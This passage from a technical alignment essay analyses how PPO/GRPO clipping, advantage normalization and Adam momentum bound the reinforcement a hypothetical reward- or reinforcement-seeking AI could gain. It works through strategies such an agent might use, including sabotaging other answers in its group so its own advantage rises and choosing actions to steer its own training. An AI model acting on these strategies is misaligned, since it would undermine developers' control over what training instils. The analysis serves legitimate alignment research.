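The starting probability also determines how much reinforcement is available and how much reward it takes to get it. For a policy with one logit and an old probability $p_0$, a sample of the action reaches the upper boundary under small steps when

$$\eta N A \ \ge\ p_0 \int_{p_0}^{1.2\,p_0} \frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}$$

| Old probability | Boundary | Largest gain by small steps | Value of $\eta N A$ needed to reach the boundary |
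|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.15 | never reaches it |

A rare action reaches its ceiling with a small advantage, so its probability rises very little. An action with probability 0.8 also has a ceiling, but reaching it takes over twenty times as much advantage as it does at 0.5. At 0.85 the clip boundary is above 1, where a probability can't reach it, so the size of the advantage matters however many steps training takes. With ten steps of size 0.1, an advantage of 1 raises the action's probability from 0.85 to 0.867, and an advantage of 40 raises it to 0.982. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for actions the agent rarely takes. In the training runs that *DAPO* describes, the tokens stopped by the upper clip had an average probability below 0.2.

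Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, use the same asymmetry to explain why random rewards improved a language model's score on a well-known mathematics benchmark but gave no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic. With random rewards, good and bad advantages balance, so Liu's three-piece function is flat in the middle and pushes the ratio inward from both sides. A token with probability 0.5 stays roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which is above 1, so it gets only the upward push and its probability tends to rise. Wu and colleagues argue that the model had memorised the benchmark and that its correct answers were made of such high-probability tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the clip's effect from other differences between memorised and new problems, but the result fits the calculation.

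The ceiling rises with each round, so an action that starts at a probability of 0.5 and reaches the boundary every time is at 0.864 after three rounds. From the fourth round on, it has no upper boundary, and the size of its advantage matters again. An action that starts at 0.01 needs 25 such rounds before it has no upper boundary, and the policy has to sample it in each of them.

Over many rounds, the clip may not change the final policy. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with small enough steps, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the expected unclipped update does. Every round begins with all ratios at 1, so the clip doesn't affect the first step. If that step is zero, so are the rest, and if it isn't, the policy moves. In their simulations with four possible answers, the share of samples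 stopped by the clip peaked early in training at between 54% and 100%, but every run still converged to the policy that unclipped training would have reached. An agent that cares about its action's probability at the end of training, rather than after one round, therefore has less reason to treat the boundary as a limit.

### Negative advantages

At even odds, a negative advantage lowers the ratio by as much as a positive advantage of the same size raises it. After one step, advantages of −1, −4, −10 and −40 give ratios of 0.975, 0.90, 0.755 and 0.24. After ten steps, the ratios are 0.78, 0.71, 0.755 and 0.24. With very many small steps, the ratio ends at 0.8 for every negative advantage, so the agent would care about avoiding a return below the baseline but not about how far below it the return was.

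The symmetry does not hold at other starting probabilities. The lower boundary is 0.8 times the old probability, which is always a valid probability, so an action can always fall to it after a bad outcome. An action that starts at 0.85 can't reach the upper boundary after a good outcome, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1. After a bad outcome, its own sample stops pushing its probability down at 0.68.

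When a sample has a negative advantage and its action has become more probable since the start of the round, PPO's clip does not limit the sample's weight in the update. The weight grows in proportion to the ratio of the action's current probability to its starting probability, so at a ratio of 3 it is three times what it was at the start. The size of a bad return therefore matters to a reinforcement-seeker. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) proposes a bound on the weight in this case. It argues that GRPO is more exposed than PPO because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so even useful tokens in a bad answer get a large negative advantage.

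### The multi-epoch objection

PPO can clip a sample only after the sample's ratio has moved away from 1, so premise 2 depends on how training reuses its data. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats each round as one ordinary policy-gradient step followed by further steps on the same data. Levelling off can occur only during these later steps. The paper proves that the error in them is at most proportional to how far the weights have moved since the start of the round.

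Counting steps is not enough, though, because the steps in a round can each use different samples. Zhang and colleagues made two updates per batch in some runs and four in others, and *DAPO* made 16. Both divided the batch into portions and went through it once, so each sample contributed to only one update.

In a single epoch, PPO uses each sample once, so a sample's own reward can't push its action to the clip boundary and then become redundant. Only other samples can have moved its ratio before PPO uses it. The sample contributes in proportion to its advantage unless those other samples have already moved the ratio past the boundary, in which case a positive advantage of any size contributes nothing. Raising the reward therefore either strengthens the reinforcement or makes no difference, and since the agent can't know in advance which will happen, more reward is still better for it on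 average.

Repeated actions are an exception. When several answers to one prompt begin with the same words, samples in the first portions of the batch can push those opening tokens to the boundary before the algorithm reaches the later samples. The curve then levels off for the group of samples, but not for any one of them. This matters less for later tokens, because different answers rarely share all the text before them.

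With several epochs, training uses each sample again after it has already changed the policy, so the ten-step calculation applies. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for this kind of reuse, so the objection makes premise 2 conditional on the training set-up rather than refuting it for PPO in general. Training must use each sample several times, the steps together must be long enough to reach the boundary, and no single step may go far past it. In the even-odds example with ten steps of 0.1, these conditions hold for advantages between about 0.8 and a little over 8. Smaller advantages never reach the boundary, and larger ones cross it in the first step, where more reward still brings more reinforcement.

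## Check whether the clip takes effect in real training

Anyone with a training run's configuration file and logs can check most of the conditions under which reinforcement levels off.

| What to look up | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps per batch, and how many of them use the same sample | With one step per batch, the clip has nothing to act on. With several steps on different portions of the batch, a sample's own reward can't carry it to the boundary. |
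| Clip range | It sets how far the ratio must move, and the upper and lower limits may differ. |
| Level of the ratio | The same range means something very different for a single token and for a whole answer. |
| Logged share of clipped samples | It gives a rough count of how often ratios leave the range. |
| Optimizer | If it uses momentum, the weights keep moving after a sample stops contributing. |

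### When training never reaches the boundary

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that making one update per batch guarantees that the clip stays inactive only if the code also computes the old and new probabilities in the same way. When both conditions hold, clipping can stay switched on for a whole run without changing any update.

In their main experiments, they trained language models on groups of four answers, with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. They made one update per group, so every ratio should have been 1. But the code computed the old probabilities with the network in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, which can make them differ slightly. At least one token's ratio was outside the clip range in 1,057 of 434,000 steps (about 0.24%). This happened in none of the 27,500 steps in an earlier set of 55 runs.

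Runs with several updates per batch clip more often, though still rarely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clip usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the share averaged about 0.1% and never exceeded 0.2%. A larger advantage therefore still produced a stronger update for nearly all tokens in those runs.

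The few clipped tokens could still be the ones that matter to the agent. Clipping 0.1% of tokens affects about four in a 4,096-token answer. In the *DAPO* runs, the upper clip applied mostly to improbable tokens, and a token that commits the model to an unusual strategy, such as a gamble, may well be improbable. To find out, a developer would have to log clipping separately for the tokens where the model chooses its strategy.

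The logged share can also overstate clipping. In Mao and colleagues' code, it counts every token whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of the advantage. A token from a good answer with a ratio of 0.7 is counted, although it still contributes in full. The share can also understate how far the policy has moved. Training code computes the ratios before each update, so the log for a round never includes the effect of the last update. With one update per batch, it misses all of the movement. In the even-odds example, an advantage of 40 took the ratio to 1.76 in one step, but the log for that round would show a clipped share of zero.

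### One ratio for a whole answer

GRPO normally computes a separate ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, compute one ratio for the whole answer, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. Their algorithm, GSPO, was developed by Alibaba's Qwen team and used for its Qwen3 models. Its ratio is

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

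where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $|y|$ the number of tokens in it. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it usually stays very close to 1, because large changes in a few tokens count for little among hundreds of others.

With the usual range for single tokens, 0.8 to 1.2, the clip in this formula would therefore almost never take effect. For a 1,000-token answer to reach a ratio of 1.2, its probability would have to grow by a factor of $1.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{79}$. Zheng and colleagues set the boundaries at 0.9997 and 1.0004 instead.

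Even with these boundaries, the clip lets the probability of a longer answer rise further. A 100-token answer reaches the upper boundary when it has become 4% more probable, and a 1,000-token answer when it has become 49% more probable. If action X in the even-odds example were a 1,000-token answer, its probability could rise from 0.5 to about 0.75 before the clip stopped it. If X were longer than about 1,730 tokens, the boundary would be at a probability above 1, so the clip would never stop the rise.

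Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They split each batch into four parts and made one update on each. GRPO used token-level boundaries of 0.8 and 1.27. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, and the gap stayed at that order of magnitude when the clipping ranges were adjusted. If GRPO's share was near the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues measured on a different model, GSPO's would have been around 10%. GSPO still learned more from the same amount of computation.

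At a share like that, clipping is no longer rare, and it removes whole answers instead of scattered tokens. But if training goes through the four portions only once, the earlier argument about a single epoch still applies, and more reward is better for the agent on average.

Ratios can also leave the range for reasons that have little to do with reward. The model in this comparison is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Zheng and colleagues found that after each update, about 10% of the experts active for the same answer changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. In GRPO training they had to store the original choice of experts and reuse it when computing the ratios. Without such a correction, the amount of reward that brings a token to the boundary is not stable, so an agent would have no fixed threshold at which to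 stop caring about reward.

### When other samples push a ratio past the boundary

In the earlier calculation, the ratio overshot the boundary because one step was too long. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* attributes the high ratios it found mostly to the other samples in the batch. Its evidence comes from the control tasks that researchers used to test PPO in its early years.

The paper proves a condition under which this happens. If a sample has a positive advantage and a ratio already above 1.2, any small enough step takes the ratio further past the boundary when the direction in which other samples move the weights also raises this sample's ratio. Mathematically, this means that the inner product of the batch's gradient and the ratio's gradient is positive. The same argument shows that, for a negative advantage, a ratio already below 0.8 can keep falling. Across a million samples,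 the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The paper suggests similar gradients from different samples as one explanation.

This kind of overshoot gives the agent no reason to want more reward on an already clipped sample, because that reward no longer affects the update. But it matters to an agent that wants to strengthen a kind of action across many situations. Suppose a batch contains action X in a hundred similar states, and half of these samples have reached the boundary. The other half still change the shared weights in proportion to their advantages, which can raise the probability of X in all hundred states. A higher reward on any sample still inside the boundary can therefore raise the probability of X further past the boundary in other states.

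The paper also proves that keeping a sample's ratio within the clip range doesn't limit how much the policy changes. With three actions, an update could leave X's probability at 0.5 and move all of Z's probability to Y. The ratio for X would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy would be infinite. An agent that cares about its wider influence on the policy, not only about X's probability, can't treat the clip on X as a limit on what it can gain.

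### Momentum

The optimizer can also carry a ratio past the boundary. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers use *momentum*, moving the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) derive that when the policy reaches the boundary, the gradient drops to zero at once but the running average shrinks only gradually, so the weights keep moving in the same direction.

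The size of this effect is easy to estimate in the even-odds example. Suppose momentum has already built up, so that each step raises the logit of X by 0.1. After four steps the ratio is 1.197, just inside the boundary, and the fifth step takes it to 1.245. Without momentum it would stay there. With a common setting, the running average keeps 90% of its value at each step, so the next five steps raise the logit by 0.09, 0.081, 0.073, 0.066 and 0.059. At the end of the ten steps, X has a probability of 0.70 and a ratio of 1.41, although its sample contributed nothing to the last five gradients. (This leaves out Adam's second running average, which rescales the steps but changes little over five of them.)

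Fontana and colleagues assume that the entire gradient from the advantages vanishes and that there is no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In a real batch, some samples are usually still inside the boundary, and their gradients may add to the drift or oppose it. So momentum makes overshoot likely but doesn't determine how large it will be.

The drift matters to a reinforcement-seeker only if a higher reward would increase it. Adam largely cancels the effect of multiplying every reward by the same number. But if one sample has a larger advantage than the others in its batch, it accounts for more of the running average and probably also for more of the drift. A high reward can then still have some of its effect after the clip has stopped the sample from contributing.

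Fontana and colleagues also note that GRPO-style methods can work with one update per batch, when the clip is inactive, and suggest that developers might leave it out. The evidence is mixed, since the model that Zhang and colleagues trained with one update per batch eventually collapsed. If developers dropped the clip, premise 2 would no longer apply to their training.

### Can the clip reinforce actions without any reward signal?

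All of this concerns whether the clip removes reinforcement. A dispute about random rewards raises the possibility that it can also add some.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included Python code, which it couldn't run, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers included code.

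They attribute this to the clip, which favours likely tokens when rewards are random, as described earlier for a token with probability 0.85. By contrast, a token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down on net once its probability passes 0.024. On this account, training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write code, which happened to be a good one.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the clip's effect by deleting the clip from the code, enlarging the portions so that each batch gave only one update, or shrinking the batch to the size of one portion. None of these runs matched the clipped run's gain in 650 steps. But when they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the runs with the clip deleted were erratic, and some reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch stayed fairly flat, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so this is weak evidence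 about the clip. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues nevertheless state the clipping explanation more firmly than they did at first.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, using several independent runs with and without the clip. They found nearly the reverse, with accuracy often improving without the clip and sometimes declining with it. They also calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction the clip makes, and concluded that the clip can't supply a useful learning signal.

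The experimental runs that improved without any clip are stronger evidence than the calculation. With random rewards, the unclipped part is positive as often as negative, so it largely cancels over many samples, but a correction that always points the same way would add up even if it were 17 times smaller.

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because these models produce fewer wrong answers that can be rewarded by accident. They measure the damage as the advantage that correct answers lose compared with accurate grading. In a group of 16 answers, the average loss is 4 if 8 answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This helps to explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. Accurate grading would have given the correct answers a total advantage equal to the average loss in each case, so the two cancel and the average push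 toward correct answers is zero.

Mao and colleagues add evidence that clipping isn't necessary for a model to improve with random rewards. Some models still improved in the 55 earlier runs, in which no ratio left the clip range. They also trained two versions of a model, saved at different points in its development, on identical answers with identical random rewards. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With answers written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Each average covers 16 runs, and the results varied widely between runs. The gain therefore depends partly on the model's starting point.

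They also show how random rewards could have a lasting effect without any bias from the clip. The updates average to zero, but they still move the weights at random. If a behaviour's frequency depends nonlinearly on the weights, the effects of opposite steps may not cancel, so its average frequency can change. The direction of that change depends on the model.

So the clip is probably not needed for the gains in accuracy. But a reinforcement-seeker cares about the probability of its actions, not about accuracy, and the two sides disagree less about how the clip affects that probability. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose with the clip and stayed about the same without it. Chen and colleagues found that *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, fell with the clip and rose without it. Both results suggest that, when rewards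 are random, the clip concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely.

Whether this counts as reinforcement depends on what the agent seeks. A general drift toward likely actions doesn't qualify under the definition given earlier, because a reward set by a coin flip doesn't depend on the action. An agent that wants its actions to become more probable for any reason would count the drift, and could benefit by choosing actions it is already likely to take. The drift would probably matter much less with informative rewards, because the advantages would consistently favor some actions over others.

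An agent that seeks reinforcement would still care about large rewards, because the actions that gain most from the drift have probabilities above about 0.83, where the upper clip never takes effect.

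## Account for the normalization of advantages

The calculations so far use advantages that haven't been normalized. Most training code first rescales the advantages in each set of samples to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward of 100 then never enters the update as a value close to 100. This seems to undermine premise 2, because the size of a reward no longer determines how far it can push the probability ratio.

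### Batches and groups

For sample $i$ in a set of $n$ samples, the normalized advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (A_j-\mu)^2}$$

Most code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Algorithms differ in which samples they normalize over. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call normalization a common trick in reinforcement learning, typically computed over an entire batch, which mixes samples from many states. According to the notes in *PPO Implementation*, PPO code normalizes each minibatch separately. GRPO normalizes over a group of answers to the same prompt. It uses rewards directly in the formula because the group's mean already serves as the baseline. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the group's mean reward and then normalizes over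 the whole batch, because its groups differ in size.

### The ceiling

Normalization limits each advantage even if the clip never takes effect. The $n$ normalized advantages sum to 0, and their squares sum to $n$. If one of them is $z$, the other $n-1$ must sum to $-z$. The squares of those others have the smallest possible sum when they are all equal, and that sum is $z^2/(n-1)$. Therefore

$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{n-1} \le n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z \le \sqrt{n-1}$$

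A sample's normalized advantage can be at most 2.65 in a group of 8 samples and 3.87 in a group of 16. It reaches that maximum only when all the other samples have the same, lower reward.

Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ under the root. This lowers the ceiling to $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, or 2.47 for 8 samples. Chen and colleagues state this lower ceiling in a lemma, but they define the standard deviation there with $n$. Two answers with rewards of 0 and 1 are a counterexample, because their normalized advantages are −1 and 1, while the lemma's bound is 0.71. Their later theorem uses the correct value.

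The size of the set isn't always obvious from a configuration file. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on multi-step tasks in groups of four attempts. For a set of four, the ceiling under the sample standard deviation would be 1.5, but the measured advantages were between 5 and 9. The code treated every step of every attempt as a separate sample, so a set could contain up to about 200 samples, for which the ceiling is about 14.

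### Eight rewards

Suppose a group has eight answers. Four earn a reward of 0, three earn 1, and the last earns $R$.

| $R$ | Advantage of the last answer | Advantage of each answer with reward 1 | Advantage of each answer with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.54 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

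Raising $R$ from 1 to 10 adds 1.62 to the last answer's advantage, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.03. The three answers with a reward of 1 lose their positive advantage at $R = 5$, where the group's mean reaches 1. When $R$ is above 5, training makes them less probable, although their own rewards haven't changed.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that, in general, as one reward grows, its normalized advantage approaches $\sqrt{n-1}$ and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so training gradually stops distinguishing between the other answers. In the example, the gap between an answer with reward 1 and one with reward 0 shrinks from 2.00 to 0.03. Li and colleagues treat this as a defect and correct it by passing rewards through a bounded function before normalizing. The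 corrected advantages still can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$, so a reinforcement-seeker would face a limit under their method too.

A short formula gives the point at which the curve levels off. If a reward is $d$ above the average of the others, and the others have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, then its normalized advantage is

$$\hat A = \sqrt{n-1}\;\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + n\,\sigma_0^2}}$$

The normalized advantage reaches 90% of its ceiling when $d$ is about $2.1\,\sigma_0\sqrt{n}$. In the group of eight, this corresponds to a reward of about 3.3. In a batch of 512 samples whose other advantages have the same average and spread, it corresponds to a reward of about 24, and raising $R$ from 10 to 100 still lifts the advantage from 14.7 to 22.5. With normalization, further increases in reward therefore stop having much effect at a much lower reward in a small group than in a large batch.

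### One action or the whole policy

An agent that cares only about the probability of the last answer has little reason to want a reward above 10. But when several answers in a group take the same action, a very high reward for one of them can weaken the update toward that action. Suppose the last answer and the three with reward 1 all took action X, and the four with reward 0 took Y. The advantages of the X answers add up to 4.00 when the last answer's reward $R$ is 1, 2.03 when it is 10 and 1.56 when it is 100. The first weight update toward X is therefore half as large at $R = 10$ as at $R = 1$. If training takes few steps, an agent that wants X to become more probable does best when all four X answers earn the same reward. With very many small steps it would be indifferent, because the probability ratio of X ends at 1.2 in all three cases.

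The same holds for a pattern of thought that leads to $k$ of the $n$ answers. The total advantage of those answers can't exceed $\sqrt{k(n-k)}$, which they reach when they all earn the same reward and all the other answers earn the same lower one. A single very high reward moves the total further below the limit. If the pattern leads to all eight answers, the total is 0 whatever they earn. An agent that cares about the whole policy would then gain nothing from a high reward as such, although it might still care which of its answers become more common.

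It could also gain when answers it doesn't care about fail. If $R$ is 1 and the three other successful answers drop to 0, the last answer's advantage rises from 1.00 to the maximum of 2.65, though its own reward stays the same. Raising $R$ to 100 and leaving the others alone gives a slightly smaller advantage.

In a post for Redwood Research, Mallen calls agents that want to outscore other attempts "zero-sum" seekers. Besides the sabotage under GRPO described earlier, Mallen suggests that algorithms with a baseline network might select for hostility toward attempts on similar but not identical inputs, and that zero-sum seekers might be less likely to collude with one another.

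Whether training favours such behaviour depends on whether one answer can affect another's reward. Gao and colleagues prove that when each reward depends only on its own answer, subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the expected update. The penalty on the other answers then averages out over many groups, as long as the code doesn't also divide by the standard deviation. When rewards depend on the whole group, as with a bonus for differing from the other answers, the expected update credits an answer in a group of $n$ with its own reward minus $1/(n-1)$ times the total it adds to the others' rewards. In a group of eight, taking one point from each of the other seven raises an answer's credit as much as earning one point.

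Gao and colleagues tested this by training a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. The reward for an answer was higher if many people gave it, and lower if the other answer in its group was the same. With two answers per group, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. A corrected algorithm, which also credits each answer with its effect on the other answers' rewards, reduced the error to 0.08. So GRPO can favour success relative to the group even when this defeats the purpose of the reward, though the experiment doesn't show that the model aimed for relative success.

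### Rewards of 0 or 1

In much of the training on mathematics and code, an automatic checker gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. No answer can earn more than 1, so the agent has no larger reward to pursue or give up and can only try to succeed more often.

The reinforcement for a success still varies. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, show that the normalized advantage of a correct answer is

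$$\hat A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the group. The only correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight correct answers among 16 has an advantage of 1. A reinforcement-seeker would therefore value the same reward almost four times as much in the first group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use a model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how often a group produces no update because its answers are all correct or all incorrect. With eight answers per problem, this would happen in 44% of groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial failures to a group in which every answer is correct. By its formula, adding one failure to eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage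 of 0.33, and adding eight failures gives each an advantage of 0.97. The reward for each correct answer is 1 in every case.

The question about reward past the clip boundary therefore arises only for graded rewards, such as a reward model's score, the share of tests that a program passes, or a sum of several rewards. Wang's experiment shows that even then, the size of a reward may matter little to a reinforcement-seeker. The models earned 10 for completing a household task in a text-based simulation and 0 for failing, plus a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward accounted for most of the remaining differences in reward between attempts, and normalization scaled these up to advantages of the usual size.

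Wang tried three weights on the prediction reward, from 0.01 to 0.1. The advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and the models ended up failing almost every task at all three weights. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of ordinary training. In these failed groups, reinforcement depended on how a reward compared with the others in its group and hardly at all on its absolute size.

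### Leaving out the division

Liu and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their reason is that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers earn the same reward, because the questions are very easy or very hard. (The variant also drops GRPO's division by the length of the answer.)

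Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage has no ceiling. In the group of eight, the last answer's advantage is 0.5 when $R$ is 1, 8.4 when it is 10 and 87.1 when it is 100. The answers with reward 1 still get negative advantages when $R$ is above 5, because the mean is still subtracted, and at $R = 100$ their advantage is −11.9. Without the division, premise 2 depends on the clip again.

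The case for dropping the division is strongest for some kinds of graded reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved performance when rewards were graded and noisy but had little effect when they were exact and either 0 or 1. *Part I* (2025), which tests common training techniques for language models, found that dropping it made training more stable when most rewards were nearly equal, as on easy problems.

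However, *GDPO* (2026) found a serious drawback to omitting the division when training models to use software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, the models used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it. Systems therefore probably differ in whether they include the division, and anyone judging the argument for a particular system has to check its code.

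The optimizer can cancel the scale of the rewards even without the division. Fontana and colleagues prove that if developers multiply every reward by the same positive number throughout training, Adam makes the same updates. The gradients scale by that number, and so does Adam's running average of them. Adam divides this average by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That square root scales by the same number, so the number cancels.

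The proof assumes that the objective contains no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, because such a penalty would not grow with the rewards. It also assumes that the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients is large compared with the constant that Adam adds to the denominator. That constant is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be too large to ignore when gradients are small.

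The result doesn't apply when only one reward grows. Fontana and colleagues point out that changing rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 has no effect, while changing them to 0, 49 and 100 does. An agent that raises its own reward from 10 to 100 while the others stay the same makes the second kind of change.

Adam limits how far a single huge reward can move the weights in one step. With common settings, in which the two running averages keep 90% and 99.9% of their values at each step, a gradient far larger than all earlier ones immediately moves each weight by about $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. An even larger gradient doesn't increase that step, although momentum keeps moving the weights in later steps.

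### A second route to the conclusion

The even-odds example shows how normalization and the clip combine. Suppose the last of the eight answers is a sample of X. The table gives the final probability ratio of X, counting only that answer's push on the policy and using the same step size of 0.1.

| Training | $R = 1$ | $R = 10$ | $R = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with the division | 1.025 | 1.065 | 1.066 |
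| Ten steps, with the division | 1.218 | 1.252 | 1.255 |
| One step, without the division | 1.012 | 1.206 | 1.975 |
| Ten steps, without the division | 1.124 | 1.206 | 1.975 |

With one step and the division, reinforcement levels off at a ratio of 1.066, well inside the clip boundary. The clip doesn't cause this levelling off, so Premise 2 is false as stated. But the conclusion still holds approximately, because a reward of 100 brings almost no more reinforcement than a reward of 10. Normalization therefore supports the conclusion in a case where the original argument fails. It may also matter more often than the clip in practice, since the clip affected so few tokens in the GRPO runs that Chen and colleagues measured.

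With several steps, normalization also strengthens the original argument, because it limits how far a single step can go past the boundary. An advantage of 40, which earlier raised the ratio of X to 1.76 in one step, requires a set of at least 1,601 samples. In a group of eight, a sample of X needs at least four steps of this size to cross the boundary through its own gradient alone.

The second route requires a small set of samples and division by the standard deviation. The clip range is a fixed setting, but the point at which normalization makes further reward add almost no reinforcement depends on the rewards of the other samples. If the other seven answers had earned rewards between 0 and 100, a reward of 100 could bring much more reinforcement than a reward of 10. To know when to stop pursuing reward, the agent would have to estimate how well its other attempts are doing.

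## Work out what the agent would choose

Premise 3 lets us infer the agent's choices from the curve of reinforcement against reward. Where the curve is flat, the agent would give up nothing for a larger reward. People often infer more than the curve supports, though, and the conclusion changes if the agent faces risk, is unsure where the boundary lies, or goes through more than one round of training.

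### What "indifferent" can mean

Suppose that returns of 10 and 100 would each raise an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and that the agent can have either one for certain. A reinforcement-seeker is indifferent between them in the strict sense, the relation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "equal in value to".

Even a slight additional preference would break an agent's strict indifference and determine its choice. An agent that cared almost entirely about reinforcement and very slightly about return would take the reward of 100 every time, and so would one with a leftover habit of preferring high scores. A model that takes the larger reward when doing so doesn't reduce its reinforcement may therefore still be a reinforcement-seeker.

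The word can also mean that the agent won't give up or risk anything for the larger reward. If the return of 100 comes with a 1% chance of a return below the baseline, the expected gain in probability drops from 0.10 to 0.098, so the agent takes the guaranteed 10. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which proposes that developers give AIs what they want when doing so requires little of the developers, describes a hypothetical AI with nearly this attitude. It would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. If the curve were perfectly flat, the agent would refuse even a smaller risk.

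An agent that seeks reinforcement would turn down a free reward of 100 in favour of 10 only if reinforcement fell as reward rose. The clip can remove the gradient but can't reverse it. Reinforcement did fall in two of the earlier calculations, but the causes were the length of the last step and the effect of one high reward on the other answers in a normalized group. The clip is therefore a poor explanation for a model that consistently refuses free reward.

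### A sure thing against a gamble

In the example with two actions, an accurate baseline puts at least one of them at or below average, so the agent can't choose between two better-than-average actions. Adding a third action allows that choice. The policy now takes a safe answer with probability 0.25, a gamble with probability 0.25 and a poor answer with probability 0.5. The safe answer always has an advantage of 2. The gamble has an advantage of 40 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages 3.1. The poor answer has an advantage of −2.55, so the policy's average advantage is zero, as an accurate baseline requires. Training doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, because doing so in a group of eight would cap the gamble's advantage of 40 at 2.65.

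A return-seeker gambles, because 3.1 is more than 2. A reinforcement-seeker also gambles if training takes one small step per batch, because the change in an action's probability is then proportional to its advantage. The expected change is therefore proportional to the expected advantage, so the gamble brings 55% more reinforcement on average than the safe answer.

Now suppose training takes very many small steps on a single sample. Any positive advantage brings the ratio to 1.2 and any negative one brings it to 0.8. The safe answer gains 0.20 for certain. The gamble's expected change is

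$$0.1 \times 0.20 - 0.9 \times 0.20 = -0.16$$

so the reinforcement-seeker plays safe. The rare success is worth no more to it than an advantage of 2 would have been, and the nine failures cost as much as nine disasters.

The result changes again when the batch holds many samples of each action. The clipped objective then depends on the sign of each action's average advantage, as Liu proved. The safe answer and the gamble both have positive averages, so both ratios end at 1.2, and the poor answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The agent is therefore indifferent between the safe answer and the gamble.

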